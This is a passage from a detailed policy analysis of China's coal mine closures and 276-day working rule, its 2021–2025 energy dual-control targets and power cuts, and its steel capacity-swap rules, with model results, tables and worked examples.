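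Rising demand also pushed up coal prices. Government stimulus had revived construction and heavy industry, and electricity use grew by 4.8 percent in the first ten months, compared with 0.8 percent a year earlier. Cold weather arrived early in the north. The planners had cut supply to fit a weak market, but demand recovered as the cut took effect.

### What full compliance would have meant

Shi and colleagues used a computer model of the coal industry to estimate what would have happened if every mine had obeyed. The model divides China into 12 regions and 102 groups of mines, each with its own costs and capacity, and connects them by rail, road, river and sea. It finds the cheapest way to meet a fixed demand for coal.

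In the model, demand was 4.7 percent below its 2015 level, in line with official figures, and imports could not exceed what China bought in 2016. No new mines or railways could be built. If thermal coal (the kind that power stations burn) ran short, spare metallurgical coal, which normally goes to steelmaking, could replace it. Any remaining shortage had to be met with fuel oil, at a much higher price.

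The table shows their main results. The shortfall is the thermal coal that the model had to replace with metallurgical coal or oil.

| Case | Total cost (billion yuan) | Average price (yuan per tonne) | Shortfall (Mtce) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 1,169 | 419 | 0 |
| Closures only | 1,185 | 462 | 0 |
| 276-day rule only | 1,258 | 683 | 90 |
| Both, with full compliance | 1,308 | 998 | 125 |
| Both, but coal-importing regions ignore the 276 days | 1,255 | 670 | 77 |
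| Both, but small mines ignore the 276 days and local state mines make half the cut | 1,234 | 618 | 12 |
| Both, but advanced mines return to 330 days | 1,224 | 504 | 0 |

The 276-day rule caused most of the damage. The closures would have done little harm on their own, but combined with the rule they made the shortage worse. This supports the view of Zhang Xiaoqiang, a former deputy head of the NDRC, that it was a mistake to close mines and limit working days at the same time.

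The cases of partial compliance are the most useful because they show that it matters which mines are exempt. When the advanced mines (large state-owned and private ones) went back to 330 days, the coal shortfall disappeared and total costs were 5 percent higher than without any cuts. When small and local mines broke the rule instead, a slight shortfall remained and the price was higher, because these mines cost more to run and were further from their customers.

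Small mines were the most likely to cheat. Shi and colleagues argue that managers of large state-owned mines risked their careers if they disobeyed, while owners of village mines had more to gain from high prices. The rule therefore constrained large state-owned mines the most, even though those were the mines the government most wanted to keep.

Costs also differed by region. With full compliance, prices were highest in the south-west, north-east, centre and east, which all bought coal from elsewhere. The largest percentage increase was in Xinjiang, a remote exporting region, where the price rose to up to three times its normal level because local buyers had to compete with provinces willing to pay more. The NDRC used the price around the Bohai ports to decide when the whole country needed more coal, although other regions had sharper increases.

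Guizhou had some of the most expensive coal in the country before the cuts, and its government had little reason to enforce them. Its mines barely reduced production, and in December 2016 the province began to subsidize local output and coal from other provinces.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the policy was "technically infeasible". That fairly describes the model's results, but the figures probably exaggerate what full compliance would have done in 2016. The model applies the rule to a whole year, although the rule lasted about seven months, and the average price depends heavily on the assumed cost of fuel oil. The model also leaves out coal stocks, which users ran down by 100 million tonnes between January and October. Unregistered mines may also have filled part of the gap.

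The result also depends on the demand forecast. When Shi and colleagues kept demand at its 2015 level, 4.7 percent higher than in their main case, the shortfall under full compliance nearly doubled, from 125 to 233 Mtce.

### A study that found benefits

Wang, Wang and Shi (2021), in *Exploring the multidimensional effects of China's coal de-capacity policy*, judged the policy more favourably. Shi worked on both studies. They compared 25 coal-producing provinces before and after 2016, using yearly data from 2010 to 2019. They found that the policy improved the industry's capacity use, productivity growth and profits. They found no significant effect on the energy used in mining, deaths per million tonnes or wages.

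Wang and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump at a cutoff, in this case the year 2016. If everything else changes smoothly, the policy explains the jump. The method is good at separating a policy's effect from a trend that was already under way. The study found no jump in deaths per million tonnes in 2016. The average was about half as high from 2016 onwards as before, but that may reflect a safety trend that began before the closures.

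The method cannot separate the policy's effects from those of anything else that began in 2016, such as the recovery in demand. Every province came under the policy in the same year, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The study also has only one observation a year for each province, which leaves very little data close to the cutoff. The 276-day rule ended before 2017, so the study mostly measures the years after the rule was reversed.

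The estimates are also weaker than the summary suggests. The paper marks the effect on capacity use as significant, but the estimate is 0.125 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.427, so by the usual test the true effect could easily be zero. The evidence for productivity has the same problem.

Only the increase in profits looks reasonably solid, and even that was larger when the researchers moved the cutoff to 2017 as a check. Coal prices rose by half, so higher profits are not surprising. Part of the gain came from the mines' customers. In the first three quarters of 2016, the five largest power companies made their first combined loss on coal-fired electricity since 2012.

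Wang and colleagues also found positive economic effects in central and western provinces but negative ones in the east. They suggest that eastern mines were already more advanced and that a "one size fits all" policy reduced their output. That fits the model, although the eastern result comes from only six provinces and has the same large margins of error.

### Closures become something to sell

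The State Council still allowed necessary new mines during the three-year freeze, through capacity swaps with a swap ratio (tonnes closed for each tonne built) above one.

In August 2016 the NDRC and two other agencies encouraged local governments to set up platforms for trading these closures as quotas. The owner of an old mine could then earn money by closing it, and a company with a good site but nothing to close could buy the right to build. As with energy quotas, the planner would not have to decide which companies should have the capacity, and would learn from the price how much a tonne of capacity was worth.

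Shi and colleagues wrote in late 2017 that the platforms had made no specific progress. However, they also cite a 2017 Chinese newspaper article about a single quota for which nine companies placed 300 bids. They give no price or swap ratio, but so many bids suggest that quotas were scarce and that buyers expected new mines to be very profitable.

Trading does not solve the problem of idle capacity. If only 43 percent of the closed capacity was in use, as in 2016, removing one tonne of actual production takes about 2.3 tonnes of closures. At any lower swap ratio, a fully used new mine would add more coal than the closures removed, while official capacity fell.

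New capacity soon exceeded the closures. The government lowered its closure goal from 250 million tonnes in 2016 to 150 million in 2017. That year it also approved new mines and began to legalize 400–500 million tonnes of capacity that companies had built without permission. Shi and colleagues cite a forecast that total capacity would rise by 200 million tonnes in 2017.

### Mining moves west

On paper, coal closures had far exceeded the original plan by 2019. The National Development and Reform Commission's *关于做好 2019 年重点领域化解过剩产能工作的通知* (2019) announced that China had closed 810 million tonnes of outdated capacity since 2016. Hao and colleagues count 540 million tonnes for 2016 and 2017, which leaves 270 million for 2018, against a goal of about 150 million.

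A change in what counted as a capacity cut may explain part of this. A 2018 notice on the website of the Guizhou Energy Bureau let provinces count reductions in a working mine's permitted output and cuts to the planned size of mines under construction. Companies could not claim central aid money for these reductions. Officials also worried about mines reopening, and the 2019 work plan, *2019 年煤炭化解过剩产能工作要点*, ordered new checks on every mine that had closed in 2016–2018.

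According to Hao and colleagues, 81 percent of the coal capacity that closed was state-owned, with small state mines accounting for 45 percent of the total. In steel, by contrast, the closures fell more heavily on small private mills.

The 276-day rule took 16 percent from every mine on paper, but actual changes in output varied widely by province. In 2016 coal output fell by 36 percent in Jilin and by over 30 percent in Chongqing, Jiangxi and Hubei, all minor producers. It fell by 14 percent in Shanxi, 7 percent in Inner Mongolia and only 2 percent in Shaanxi, and it rose by 6 percent in Xinjiang. The rule therefore had almost no visible effect in some of the provinces with the most coal.

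Shaanxi's output held up even though it closed far more than it had planned. SteelOrbis reported that the province shut 62 mines with 29.3 million tonnes of capacity in 2016, against a plan for 42 mines and 18.2 million tonnes. Shanxi claimed to have closed more than any other province, but its figure in SteelOrbis' *Shanxi Province to eliminate 20 million mt of coal capacity in 2017* (2017) was only 23.3 million tonnes. In 2017 it closed another 22.7 million tonnes while its output grew by 43 million, to 875 million, according to Ouyang (2018), in *Shanxi Province's coal output rises by 43.32 percent in 2017*. (The headline mistakes millions of tonnes for a percentage.)

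National coal output rose by 3.3 percent in 2017 (Yicai Global, 2018). Hao and colleagues found that the west had closed less capacity than the centre and east, and had added more. Mining jobs fell most in places that were already losing their mines, such as Hubei, which lost 38 percent of its miners, compared with 3 percent in Shanxi.

The industry also became more concentrated. The eight largest companies produced 36 percent of China's coal in 2016 and 42 percent in 2018. In Shanxi, the eight largest held less than half of the market before 2016, but after mergers in 2020 two companies held 61 percent, according to Yu, Shi and Luo (2024) in *竞争企业间部分所有权、去产能政策与中国煤炭高价*. Larger companies are easier to monitor, but they have more power to keep prices high.

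### Checking mines one by one

After the coal shortage of 2021, the government wanted more coal, and output reached 4,666 million tonnes in 2024, according to the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025). That was over a third more than in 2016. By 2025 there was too much coal again and prices were falling. Some mines made up for lower prices by producing more than their permits allowed.

This time the government targeted only mines that exceeded their own limits. In a notice dated 10 July 2025, the National Energy Administration ordered month-long inspections in eight provinces and regions and warned that it might shut offenders, as Bloomberg reported in *China launches inspections to halt excessive coal production* (2025). Inspectors had to compare each mine's 2024 output with its permitted capacity and, for the first half of 2025, look for mines that had exceeded their monthly share of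 that capacity by more than 10 percent. The deadline was 15 August, according to Mysteel's *Impact of overmining crackdown on China's coking coal supply limited so far* (2025).

The clearest result came from Inner Mongolia, which ordered 15 mines in the city of Ordos to stop production, according to Reuters' *China's Inner Mongolia halts coal mines for exceeding output plans, document shows* (2025). The mines had exceeded their limits by more than 10 percent in the first half of the year. They could restart only after a safety inspection, but Mining Technology noted that the order set no date for one. The length of the shutdown therefore depended on how soon the local regulator chose to inspect them.

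National coal output was 3.0 percent higher in June 2025 than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Energy Production in June 2025* (2025). It then fell year on year by 3.8 percent in July, 3.2 percent in August and 1.8 percent in September, according to the bureau's bulletins for those months.

The checks probably did not cause most of this drop. The July figure includes the days before the notice. Creamer Media (2025) reported that regulators were also restricting production because they feared an accident before a military parade on 3 September. The ten largest mining companies produced 2 percent more in July than in June, according to Mysteel's *Top 10 Chinese coal miners' production in July rises 2% MoM* (2025), so the drop must have come from smaller producers.

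In May 2026 an explosion at a mine in Shanxi killed 82 people and led to strict safety inspections across the province. National coal output in June was 9.7 percent lower than a year earlier, the steepest fall since 2016, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News (2026). The inspections concerned safety rather than permitted output, but they reduced production far more than the 2025 checks had.

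In August 2026 the NDRC and the National Energy Administration published their coal plan for 2026–2030. According to Xinhua's *China eyes modern coal industry by 2030 for secure, green energy mix* (2026), the plan continues the shift towards large mines in a few regions. By 2030, large modern mines should have 87 percent of the country's coal capacity, and five supply bases should produce more than 80 percent of its coal. A researcher at a coal-industry planning institute expected small, accident-prone mines and those running out of coal to close faster.

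## 2021–2025: warnings, power cuts and a looser cap

The NDRC usually graded provinces on energy once a year. In 2021, the first year of the 14th Five-Year Plan, it issued quarterly grades as well, so provinces that were falling behind could find out with months left to respond. The plan required national energy intensity to fall by 13.5 percent by 2025, or nearly 3 percent a year.

### The traffic-light table

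Each province received two grades, one for energy intensity and one for total energy use. In the official table, *2021年上半年各地区能耗双控目标完成情况晴雨表*, red stands for a very serious situation, orange for a fairly serious one and green for generally smooth progress. For intensity, red meant that a province's energy intensity had risen, and orange meant that it had fallen more slowly than needed to reach the province's target. Tibet again had no data.

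In the first quarter, only 10 of the 30 provinces were on track for both targets (Xu and Singh, 2021, for Reuters). Zhejiang, Guangdong, Guangxi and Yunnan were graded red on both. In its notice of 24 May, the NDRC told provinces with red or orange grades to find out what had gone wrong and fix it quickly, but did not tell them how.

The grades for the first half of the year came out in August. The National Development and Reform Commission's *Barometer of the achievement of dual control targets for energy consumption* (2021) lists nine red grades for intensity and eight for total use. Ten provinces received at least one red grade, and seven of them were red on both measures. The table sorts all 30 provinces by their two grades.

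| | Total use: red | Total use: orange | Total use: green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity: red | Qinghai, Ningxia, Guangxi, Guangdong, Fujian, Yunnan, Jiangsu | Xinjiang, Shaanxi | none |
| Intensity: orange | none | Zhejiang, Sichuan, Anhui | Henan, Gansu, Guizhou, Shanxi, Heilongjiang, Liaoning, Jiangxi |
| Intensity: green | Hubei | none | Shanghai, Chongqing, Beijing, Tianjin, Hunan, Shandong, Jilin, Hainan, Hebei, Inner Mongolia |

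Argus' *China issues new warnings over provincial energy use* (2021) has figures that explain Hubei's seemingly contradictory grades. Hubei's GDP was 28.5 percent higher than in the first half of 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of its economy, and its electricity use was 24.9 percent higher. Its energy use had therefore risen far too quickly for the cap but more slowly than its GDP. In Guangdong, GDP had grown by 13.0 percent and electricity use by 22.9 percent, so the province failed on both measures. Because every province was being compared with the first months of the pandemic, the grades partly reflected how each had come out of lockdown.

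Inner Mongolia was the only province to fail its energy assessment for 2019. In 2020 the central government summoned its officials to Beijing and told them to stop pleading special conditions. By mid-2021 the province was rated green on both targets, and the order of the provinces in the official table implies that it had made the largest cut in energy intensity.

The August notice also imposed a penalty in the nine provinces that were red on intensity. Any city there whose energy intensity had risen had to stop approving energy-hungry, high-emission projects for the rest of the year, except major national ones. The freeze applied city by city, not to whole provinces as Argus described.

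### Factories and homes lose power

At least 20 provinces restricted electricity use in August and September 2021, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2021) at Columbia University. They included the big manufacturing provinces of Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong. In the north-east, which had the worst shortages, grid operators rationed electricity to homes.

S&P Global (2021) reported that the provinces with red grades had cut power, especially to energy-intensive industries. In Guangdong and Jiangsu, which together had more than a fifth of the country's industrial capacity, the measures affected makers of chemicals, steel, other metals and building materials.

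Some of the rationing began well before August. After Ningxia's first warning, the city of Zhongwei told 22 producers of steel, ferro-alloys, calcium carbide and silicon carbide to restrict output from 3 June to 31 December. Guangdong, Guangxi and Yunnan had also told factories to stagger production by the time Reuters reported the first-quarter grades. In Shaanxi, tighter energy controls and China's new carbon pledges helped halt work on a planned $20 billion state-owned coal-chemicals plant.

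### Energy targets or a coal shortage?

Many people blamed the power cuts on the energy targets. The main alternative explanation is a shortage of coal, combined with government control of electricity prices. Power stations had to pay more for coal but could not raise their electricity prices to match. If a station burns 306 grams of coal equivalent per kilowatt-hour (the national target for 2020), each 100-yuan rise in the price of a tonne of coal equivalent adds about 0.03 yuan to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. By June 2021, some power companies reported that their unit coal costs had risen by half in a year. A station that loses money on every kilowatt-hour has good reason to buy less coal and generate less. In late September, coastal regions had about ten days of coal in stock. Weak hydropower added to the shortage in the south-west.

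Judging by the NDRC's grades, a lack of electricity explains the power cuts in the three north-eastern provinces, Shandong and Hunan better than energy targets do. If targets had caused most of the cuts, the provinces with red grades should have suffered most. But none of the north-eastern provinces had a red grade, and Jilin was green on both targets. Shandong and Hunan also restricted power, although both were green throughout and had no target to catch up with.

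Zhongwei is the clearest case on the other side. After a warning about energy use, the city restricted firms in energy-intensive industries until 31 December, the last day of the year for which the NDRC would assess its province. That end date suggests the city was not responding to a coal shortage, since no one could have known in June when a shortage would end.

Xu and Singh reported that Guangdong and Yunnan told factories to stagger production both because electricity was short and because energy intensity had to fall. S&P Global argued that the energy curbs triggered problems that had been building for months, and that the NDRC had partly intended the curbs to hold down demand before a difficult winter. On that account, officials were using the energy targets partly to ration scarce coal.

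The Center on Global Energy Policy ranks high coal prices and weak hydropower as the main causes of the power cuts. It also notes that some analysts suspected fossil-fuel interests of exaggerating the energy targets' role. That ranking seems right for the country as a whole, but the targets probably mattered more in determining which factories lost power and, in places like Zhongwei, when they lost it.

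It is less clear whether the mine closures of 2016–2018 contributed. Without them, owners might have reopened some idle mines once prices rose, but national output had been growing again since 2017. The evidence is better for a more recent problem in Inner Mongolia, which produces about a quarter of China's coal. An investigation into 20 years of corruption in the region's coal industry helped reduce its output by 3.3 percent in 2020, while output in Shanxi and Shaanxi grew by 7 to 10 percent. If Inner Mongolia's output had also grown by 7 percent, the region would have produced over 100 million tonnes more.

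Between late August and early October 2021, Inner Mongolia approved about 140 million tonnes of additional mining capacity. New mines on that scale can't be built in six weeks, so much of the shortage probably came from limits on how much existing mines were allowed to produce. The earlier closures may have left the industry with less spare capacity, but the evidence doesn't show how much less.

### The September scheme, clause by clause

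In late July the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, had called for an end to "campaign-style carbon reduction", which observers took as a warning to overzealous local governments. On 16 September, during the power cuts, the NDRC announced changes to dual control. It admitted in the scheme, *完善能源消费强度和总量双控制度方案* (2021), that its limits on total energy use had lacked flexibility.

Each province would now have a binding base target for energy intensity and a somewhat more demanding incentive target. If a province reached the incentive target, the NDRC would not assess its total energy use for that five-year period, so the province could exceed its cap.

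Suppose a province's incentive target is a 15 percent cut in energy intensity and its economy grows by 40 percent over the five years. If it just reaches the target, it uses 19 percent more energy (1.40 × 0.85 = 1.19) and faces no penalty for exceeding its cap. If its economy grows by 60 percent, it can use 36 percent more without penalty. A province that misses its base target has already failed on the binding measure. The cap therefore matters most to provinces that meet the base target but miss the incentive target.

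The gap between the base and incentive targets could be narrow. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于做好2021年规上工业和通信业重点用能单位能耗总量和强度“双控”目标有关工作的通知* (2021) set a base target of about 2.5 percent for the city's larger industrial firms that year and an incentive target of 3.7 percent. It also capped the increase in energy use by industry and telecoms at 1.5 Mtce. The notice is dated 30 November, so districts and firms had a month left to meet the targets.

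The central government would keep part of the national total in reserve for major projects and renewable energy. It could also exempt some or all of a project's energy use from the host province's assessment if the central leadership had approved the project and it began production during the plan period. Provinces had asked for this in the 13th plan. The exemption is fair to a province that hosts a plant serving the whole country, but it also gives every province a reason to have its favourite projects classed as national.

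**Renewable energy.** Each province already had a minimum share of electricity that had to come from renewable sources, and a higher incentive share. If a province exceeded its incentive share, all the renewable electricity it used above the minimum would stop counting towards its energy cap. *2021年各省（区、市）可再生能源电力消纳责任权重* lists Jiangsu's minimum share for 2021 as 16.5 percent and its incentive share as 18.2 percent. For every 100 billion kilowatt-hours Jiangsu used, a renewable share of 18.5 percent would have exempted 2 billion, while a share of 18.0 percent would have exempted none. This gave a province just below its incentive share a strong reason to buy a little more wind power, but gave a province far below it almost no reason to do so.

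A province that needed more energy for projects meeting national standards could buy part of another province's allowance, as long as it still met its own base target for energy intensity. The seller had to be making good progress on intensity and have allowance to spare. The central government would then adjust both provinces' caps, so the trade did not raise the national total.

The waiver weakened this market because a fast-growing province could avoid its cap by reaching the incentive target. It would buy an allowance only if that cost less than the extra efficiency improvement needed to reach the target.

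**Approval of energy-intensive projects.** Provinces had to list every energy-intensive, high-emission project, whether operating, under construction or planned. The NDRC and other ministries would advise on whether to approve new projects that would use 50,000 tce or more a year. This threshold was low, at less than half the 2020 cap for the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. Provinces handled smaller projects themselves. Banks could not lend to any project that failed the requirements. A province behind on its base target also had to slow approvals and make each new energy-intensive project offset its energy use with equal or larger cuts elsewhere.

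S&P Global described the scheme as adding to the pressure on provinces because these approval rules were stricter about new plants, even though other clauses gave provinces more freedom over their totals.

The NDRC also changed how it would divide the targets. It would put particular emphasis on how much GDP each province produced per unit of energy, and consider about ten other factors, including natural resources, industrial structure, potential to save energy and results in the previous plan. Efficient, fast-growing provinces would get somewhat larger energy allowances. The scheme has no numerical weights for these factors, so a province still could not calculate its share.

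### Raw materials and the plan of January 2022

The State Council went further in its energy-saving plan for 2021–2025, published on 24 January 2022. The plan, *第14次5か年計画期間の省エネルギー・排出削減に関する総合取り組み計画* (2021, in Japanese translation), repeats the target of a 13.5 percent cut in energy intensity but sets no national ceiling on energy use. It includes only an instruction to keep total use under reasonable control.

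Provincial plans followed the same pattern. Inner Mongolia aimed to cut energy intensity by 15 percent and Chongqing by 14 percent. Both promised to keep total energy use reasonable but gave no figure. Under the previous plan, the State Council had set a fixed limit on how much energy use in each could grow.

Provinces would still set yearly limits on total energy use, but would calculate them from their own GDP growth targets and their base targets for energy intensity. A province that planned to grow by 6 percent and cut intensity by 3 percent could use 2.8 percent more energy (1.06 × 0.97 = 1.028). If it grew by 8 percent instead, it could raise its limit to allow a 4.8 percent increase. A limit calculated this way is the intensity target converted into tonnes, so it adds no further restriction, and a province can loosen it in advance by setting a higher growth target.

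The plan also removed two kinds of energy from the calculations. The first was renewable electricity that a province added during the plan period, which no longer counted towards its total. This replaced the complicated threshold in the September scheme. Renewable electricity still counted towards energy intensity, according to IHS Markit's *China refines dual-control scheme* (2022), so a province that ran wasteful factories on wind power would still harm its grade.

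The second was fuel used as raw material, such as coal, oil or gas turned into chemicals. The State Council excluded this from both total energy use and energy intensity, because the process mostly changes the form of the energy instead of consuming it. Energy quotas had previously held back the coal-to-chemicals industry. Dialogue Earth's *China to loosen energy consumption caps, and focus on energy intensity* raises the objection that turning coal into chemicals still causes substantial emissions and uses a lot of water.

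The exclusion created a new measurement problem, because a coal-chemicals plant burns some of its coal for heat and turns the rest into products, and only the coal turned into products is exempt. In 2023, Shanxi's energy and statistics bureaus told cities to compile figures on raw-material use for 2020 and 2021 and to supervise what firms reported. They also told officials to compare firms' statistical returns with their energy reports. Both sets of figures came from the firms, which had an interest in classifying as much coal as possible as raw material.

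### Was the cap repaired or emptied?

These changes arguably fixed a cap that was too rigid. The old cap counted wind power the same as coal, depended on growth forecasts and restricted poorer provinces that were trying to catch up. IHS Markit adds that Beijing would assess the intensity target only once, at the end of the five years, so provinces would no longer have to rush to meet it every December.

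The argument against the looser cap is that a cap has to hold when growth is faster than expected, and this one no longer did. Provinces could raise it if their economies grew quickly, or be exempt from it if they reached the incentive target. Without a national ceiling, the provincial limits did not have to add up to any particular total.

The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) announced in June 2026 that energy intensity had fallen by 16.1 percent over 2021–2025, well beyond the 13.5 percent target. But this figure excludes energy used as raw material and all non-fossil energy, including nuclear power. The government had made neither exclusion when it announced the target in March 2021.

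The bureau's other figures show how much difference the exclusions made. Total energy use rose by 24.2 percent, while GDP grew by 5.4 percent a year, or about 30 percent over the period, so energy intensity fell by only about 4.5 percent with nothing excluded. Non-fossil energy rose from 16.0 to 21.7 percent of the total, and excluding it makes the fall about 11 percent.

| Energy left out of the calculation | Cut in energy intensity, 2021–2025 |
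|---|---|
| None | about 4.5% |
| Non-fossil energy | about 11% |
| Non-fossil energy and raw materials (official result) | 16.1% |
| Target | 13.5% |

On these figures, excluding non-fossil energy would not have been enough for China to meet its target without also excluding raw-material use. The raw-material exclusion lowers measured energy use in both 2020 and 2025, so it improves the result only if raw-material use grew faster than other fossil energy use. To produce the official figure, raw-material use must have grown by at least 270 Mtce, about two-fifths of the total increase in fossil energy use. This estimate is rough because rounding or later data revisions could account for some of the 270 Mtce.

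The yearly results were also poor before the method changed. Energy intensity fell by 0.1 percent in 2022 and 0.5 percent in 2023, according to Table.Media's *Sinolytics Radar* (2024). The government had dropped its yearly target for 2022, then set lower ones of 2 percent for 2023 and 2.5 percent for 2024. In April 2025, *China can meet most 2025 climate targets, except carbon intensity goal* (Yin, 2025) described the five-year target as no longer challenging. The new method, which by then excluded added renewable energy from intensity as well, put the cut at 10.8 percent by the end of 2024. CREA's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a similar revision of the carbon figures.

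Bad luck explains some of the weak result. Yin mentions strict pandemic controls in the first two years and a 2022 drought that reduced hydropower and increased coal use. Factories still became more efficient. Between 2020 and 2025, the energy needed to make a tonne of product fell by 12.1 percent for cement and 3.4 percent for aluminium. Thermal power stations, however, used only 0.9 percent less coal per kilowatt-hour.

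The changes therefore both fixed a flaw in the cap and loosened it. Leaving out renewable energy fixed a real flaw, since almost half of the growth in energy use came from non-fossil sources that the government wanted to expand. But the cap also stopped restraining fossil energy. Given China's actual economic growth, a ceiling consistent with the original 13.5 percent target would have let total energy use rise by about 620 Mtce, while fossil energy use alone rose by about 660 Mtce.

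## 2014–2026: swapping old steel capacity for new

Closing furnaces could not shrink the steel industry while firms were free to build new ones. In October 2013 the State Council, which put the industry's capacity use at 72 percent, required capacity swaps for new plants. MIIT published detailed rules for steel, aluminium, cement and glass on 31 July 2014 (Zheng 2014, *MIIT announces new capacity-cutting plan*).

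MIIT has tightened the rules several times since, most recently on 18 May 2026. It has also twice stopped approving steel swaps because capacity kept growing.

### From application to start-up

A firm that wants to build a furnace must first find eligible old ones to replace. Under the current rules, MIIT's *钢铁行业产能置换实施办法* (2026), a furnace is eligible if it appears on the equipment lists that provinces and the regulator of central state-owned firms sent to the State Council in 2016, or if its owner built it legally in 2016 or later. Furnaces closed to meet the 2016–2018 targets are not eligible, and neither are those whose owners accepted closure subsidies. Otherwise the same closure could count as a capacity cut and then be used to justify new capacity. Induction furnaces and foundry furnaces are also ineligible.

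The firm then converts furnaces into tonnes. Old furnaces on the 2016 lists keep the capacity shown there. For newer furnaces, and for the one it plans to build, the firm uses an official table based on size. A blast furnace of 420 cubic metres counts as 0.50 million tonnes of iron a year, and one of 2,500 cubic metres as 2.13 million. The firm interpolates between entries, so a furnace of 1,600 cubic metres counts as:

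1.37 + (1,600 − 1,580) ÷ (1,780 − 1,580) × (1.52 − 1.37) = 1.385 million tonnes

These figures are conventions, and officials have changed them. In the 2014 conversion table, an electric furnace that holds 100 tonnes counted as 1.00 million tonnes of ordinary steel a year. Since 2017 the same furnace has counted as 0.75 million tonnes. Under the 2017 rules, the table was only for calculating swap ratios and did not certify what a plant could produce.

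The firm sends its plan to the industry department of the province where it wants to build. The plan lists each furnace the firm will build or close. The department checks the plan and posts it online for at least 15 working days so that the public can object. If the department approves the plan, the firm can register the project and apply for its energy and environmental permits.

Under Chongqing's 2022 procedure, experts visit any plant in the city that gives up capacity, measure the equipment and compare it with permits, purchase contracts and electricity bills. They visit again after the owner has dismantled the equipment. The owner must provide the demolition contract, photographs and video from before, during and after the work, and a written promise not to use the same closure twice. A steelmaker has to remove the transformer and the production platform as well as the furnace. The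 city inspects the new plant before it starts up. A firm breaks the rules if it wins approval for a small furnace and builds a large one.

National rules let a firm keep its old furnace until just before the new one starts, so it can keep producing while it builds, and years can pass between approval and closure. Kunming Steel, in the south-western province of Yunnan, announced a swap in December 2017, began building in August 2020 and planned to start production in February 2022. According to Yunnan's completion check, its new blast furnace counted as 2.13 million tonnes of capacity. The company gave up a furnace worth 1.70 million tonnes and used 0.43 million tonnes of credit from another at Honghe Steel, for a ratio of 1:1. At today's standard ratio, it would have needed to close 3.20 million tonnes.

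MIIT let Kunming Steel keep its old furnace as industrial heritage. According to the check, workers had removed the furnace's water, power and gas connections and its drive machinery, so it would be hard to restart.

### Selling a closure

A firm without enough old capacity can buy closure credit from another. The two firms agree on a sale, and the seller's province confirms that the seller's furnace exists and qualifies. If the seller belongs to the central government, its parent company makes this check and the state-assets regulator confirms the result. The province or parent company then publishes a notice of the transfer, which the buyer cites in its swap plan. The seller's province supervises the demolition and reports it to the buyer's province.

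Credits can be small. A 2021 swap notice from Guizhou covers Juxin Steel, which wanted to build an electric furnace that counted as 500,000 tonnes of capacity, but its two old furnaces counted as only 490,000. Hexing Metal Products was closing furnaces that counted as 520,000 tonnes and needed 505,000 tonnes for its own project. The remaining 15,000 tonnes went to Juxin, which brought its swap ratio to 1.01:1.

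Trade in steel credits has the same advantage as trade in coal quotas, but it also favours idle plants as sellers, because their owners give up almost nothing by selling, whereas the owner of a busy furnace gives up its profits. The cheapest credits are therefore likely to come from plants that produce no steel, and the buyers use them to build working plants.

The 2017 rules did little to prevent this. They excluded furnaces that owners had already dismantled, but a furnace could sit idle for years and still earn full credit. They also didn't limit how many buyers could share one furnace's credit. The 2021 rules limited each furnace to two buyers and excluded "zombie" firms that had not been restructured or liquidated. Sellers could still leave part of a furnace's credit unsold if they explained why. Xiao Bangguo, the director of a steel-industry planning institute, said firms had split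 credits, moved them between projects and held them unused for long periods, according to China Policy's *new steel rules sunset capacity trading, push consolidation* (2026).

### Four versions of the rules

The 2014 ratios below come from *Can China's new steel capacity rules accelerate its green transition?*, an article by a researcher at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). The first figure in each ratio is the old capacity that must close. "Sensitive regions" are areas with heavy air pollution or strict air-quality controls, such as the region around Beijing and the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai.

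| Rules | Sensitive regions | Other regions | After a merger | Electric furnaces | Limits on transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.25:1 | 1:1 | – | No special terms | – |
| 2017 | 1.25:1 | Above 1:1, no figure | – | 1:1 if a firm replaces its own converter | None into provinces that have missed their capacity targets |
| 2021 | 1.5:1 | 1.25:1 | 1.25:1 in sensitive regions, 1.1:1 elsewhere | 1:1, now also for replacing an old electric furnace | As in 2017, and at most two buyers per furnace |
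| May 2026 | 1.5:1 | 1.5:1 | 1.25:1 | 1:1 in both cases | None into sensitive regions or between them; one buyer per furnace; no stand-alone sales between firms after two years |

In 2017, a firm outside the sensitive regions could comply by closing only slightly more capacity than it built. Fastmarkets' *China’s stricter steel capacity swap ratios to cool overheated raw materials markets* quotes MIIT as explaining in 2021 that the old ratio was "a bit low", which had made it hard to limit output growth. MIIT also added about 40 cities to the sensitive regions that year.

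A firm that replaces a converter with an electric furnace gets the 1:1 ratio only if it also closes the blast furnace that supplied the converter. Without that condition, the blast furnace could keep making iron for someone else.

### More steel from less capacity

A swap can reduce a mill's registered capacity and still raise its output. For example, a hypothetical mill is registered at 3 million tonnes of steel a year but makes only 2 million, because 1 million tonnes of its capacity is idle. At a ratio of 1.5:1, it closes all 3 million tonnes and builds a new plant of 2 million tonnes. If it runs the new plant at 120 percent of its design capacity, it makes 2.4 million tonnes a year, a fifth more than before, even though its registered capacity has fallen by a third.

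The change in output depends on three numbers:

new output ÷ old output = running rate of new plant ÷ (swap ratio × share of old capacity in use)

For this mill, that is 1.2 ÷ (1.5 × 0.667) = 1.2. To keep its output from rising, the government would have to set the ratio at 1.8:1.

A running rate of 120 percent is not extreme. Market sources told S&P Global (Zhang 2024) that many mills could reach 150 percent of designed capacity with better technology and more scrap. At that rate, the hypothetical mill would make 3.0 million tonnes, 50 percent more than before.

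If the idle 1 million tonnes earned no credit, the mill could build only 1.33 million tonnes of new capacity (2 ÷ 1.5). Even running at 120 percent of design capacity, it would make 1.6 million tonnes, a fifth less than before. Excluding idle plant can therefore matter more than raising the ratio.

The 2026 rules exclude long-idle plant, but this would not affect the invented mill, because the test covers all the ironmaking and steelmaking equipment that the firm or its group owns. A firm loses its credit only if, for two years in a row, it used less than 25 percent of its total capacity or ran for fewer than 90 days a year. The mill uses 67 percent, so its cold furnace still counts in full. If the idle 1 million tonnes belonged to a separate firm that had shut down, the exclusion would apply and the mill could no longer buy that firm's credit.

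Even a firm that uses 30 percent of its capacity passes the test. If it were registered at 3 million tonnes, it would be making 0.9 million. After a swap at 1.5:1, it would have 2 million tonnes of new capacity and could make 2.4 million by running the new plant at 120 percent.

### The halt of 2020

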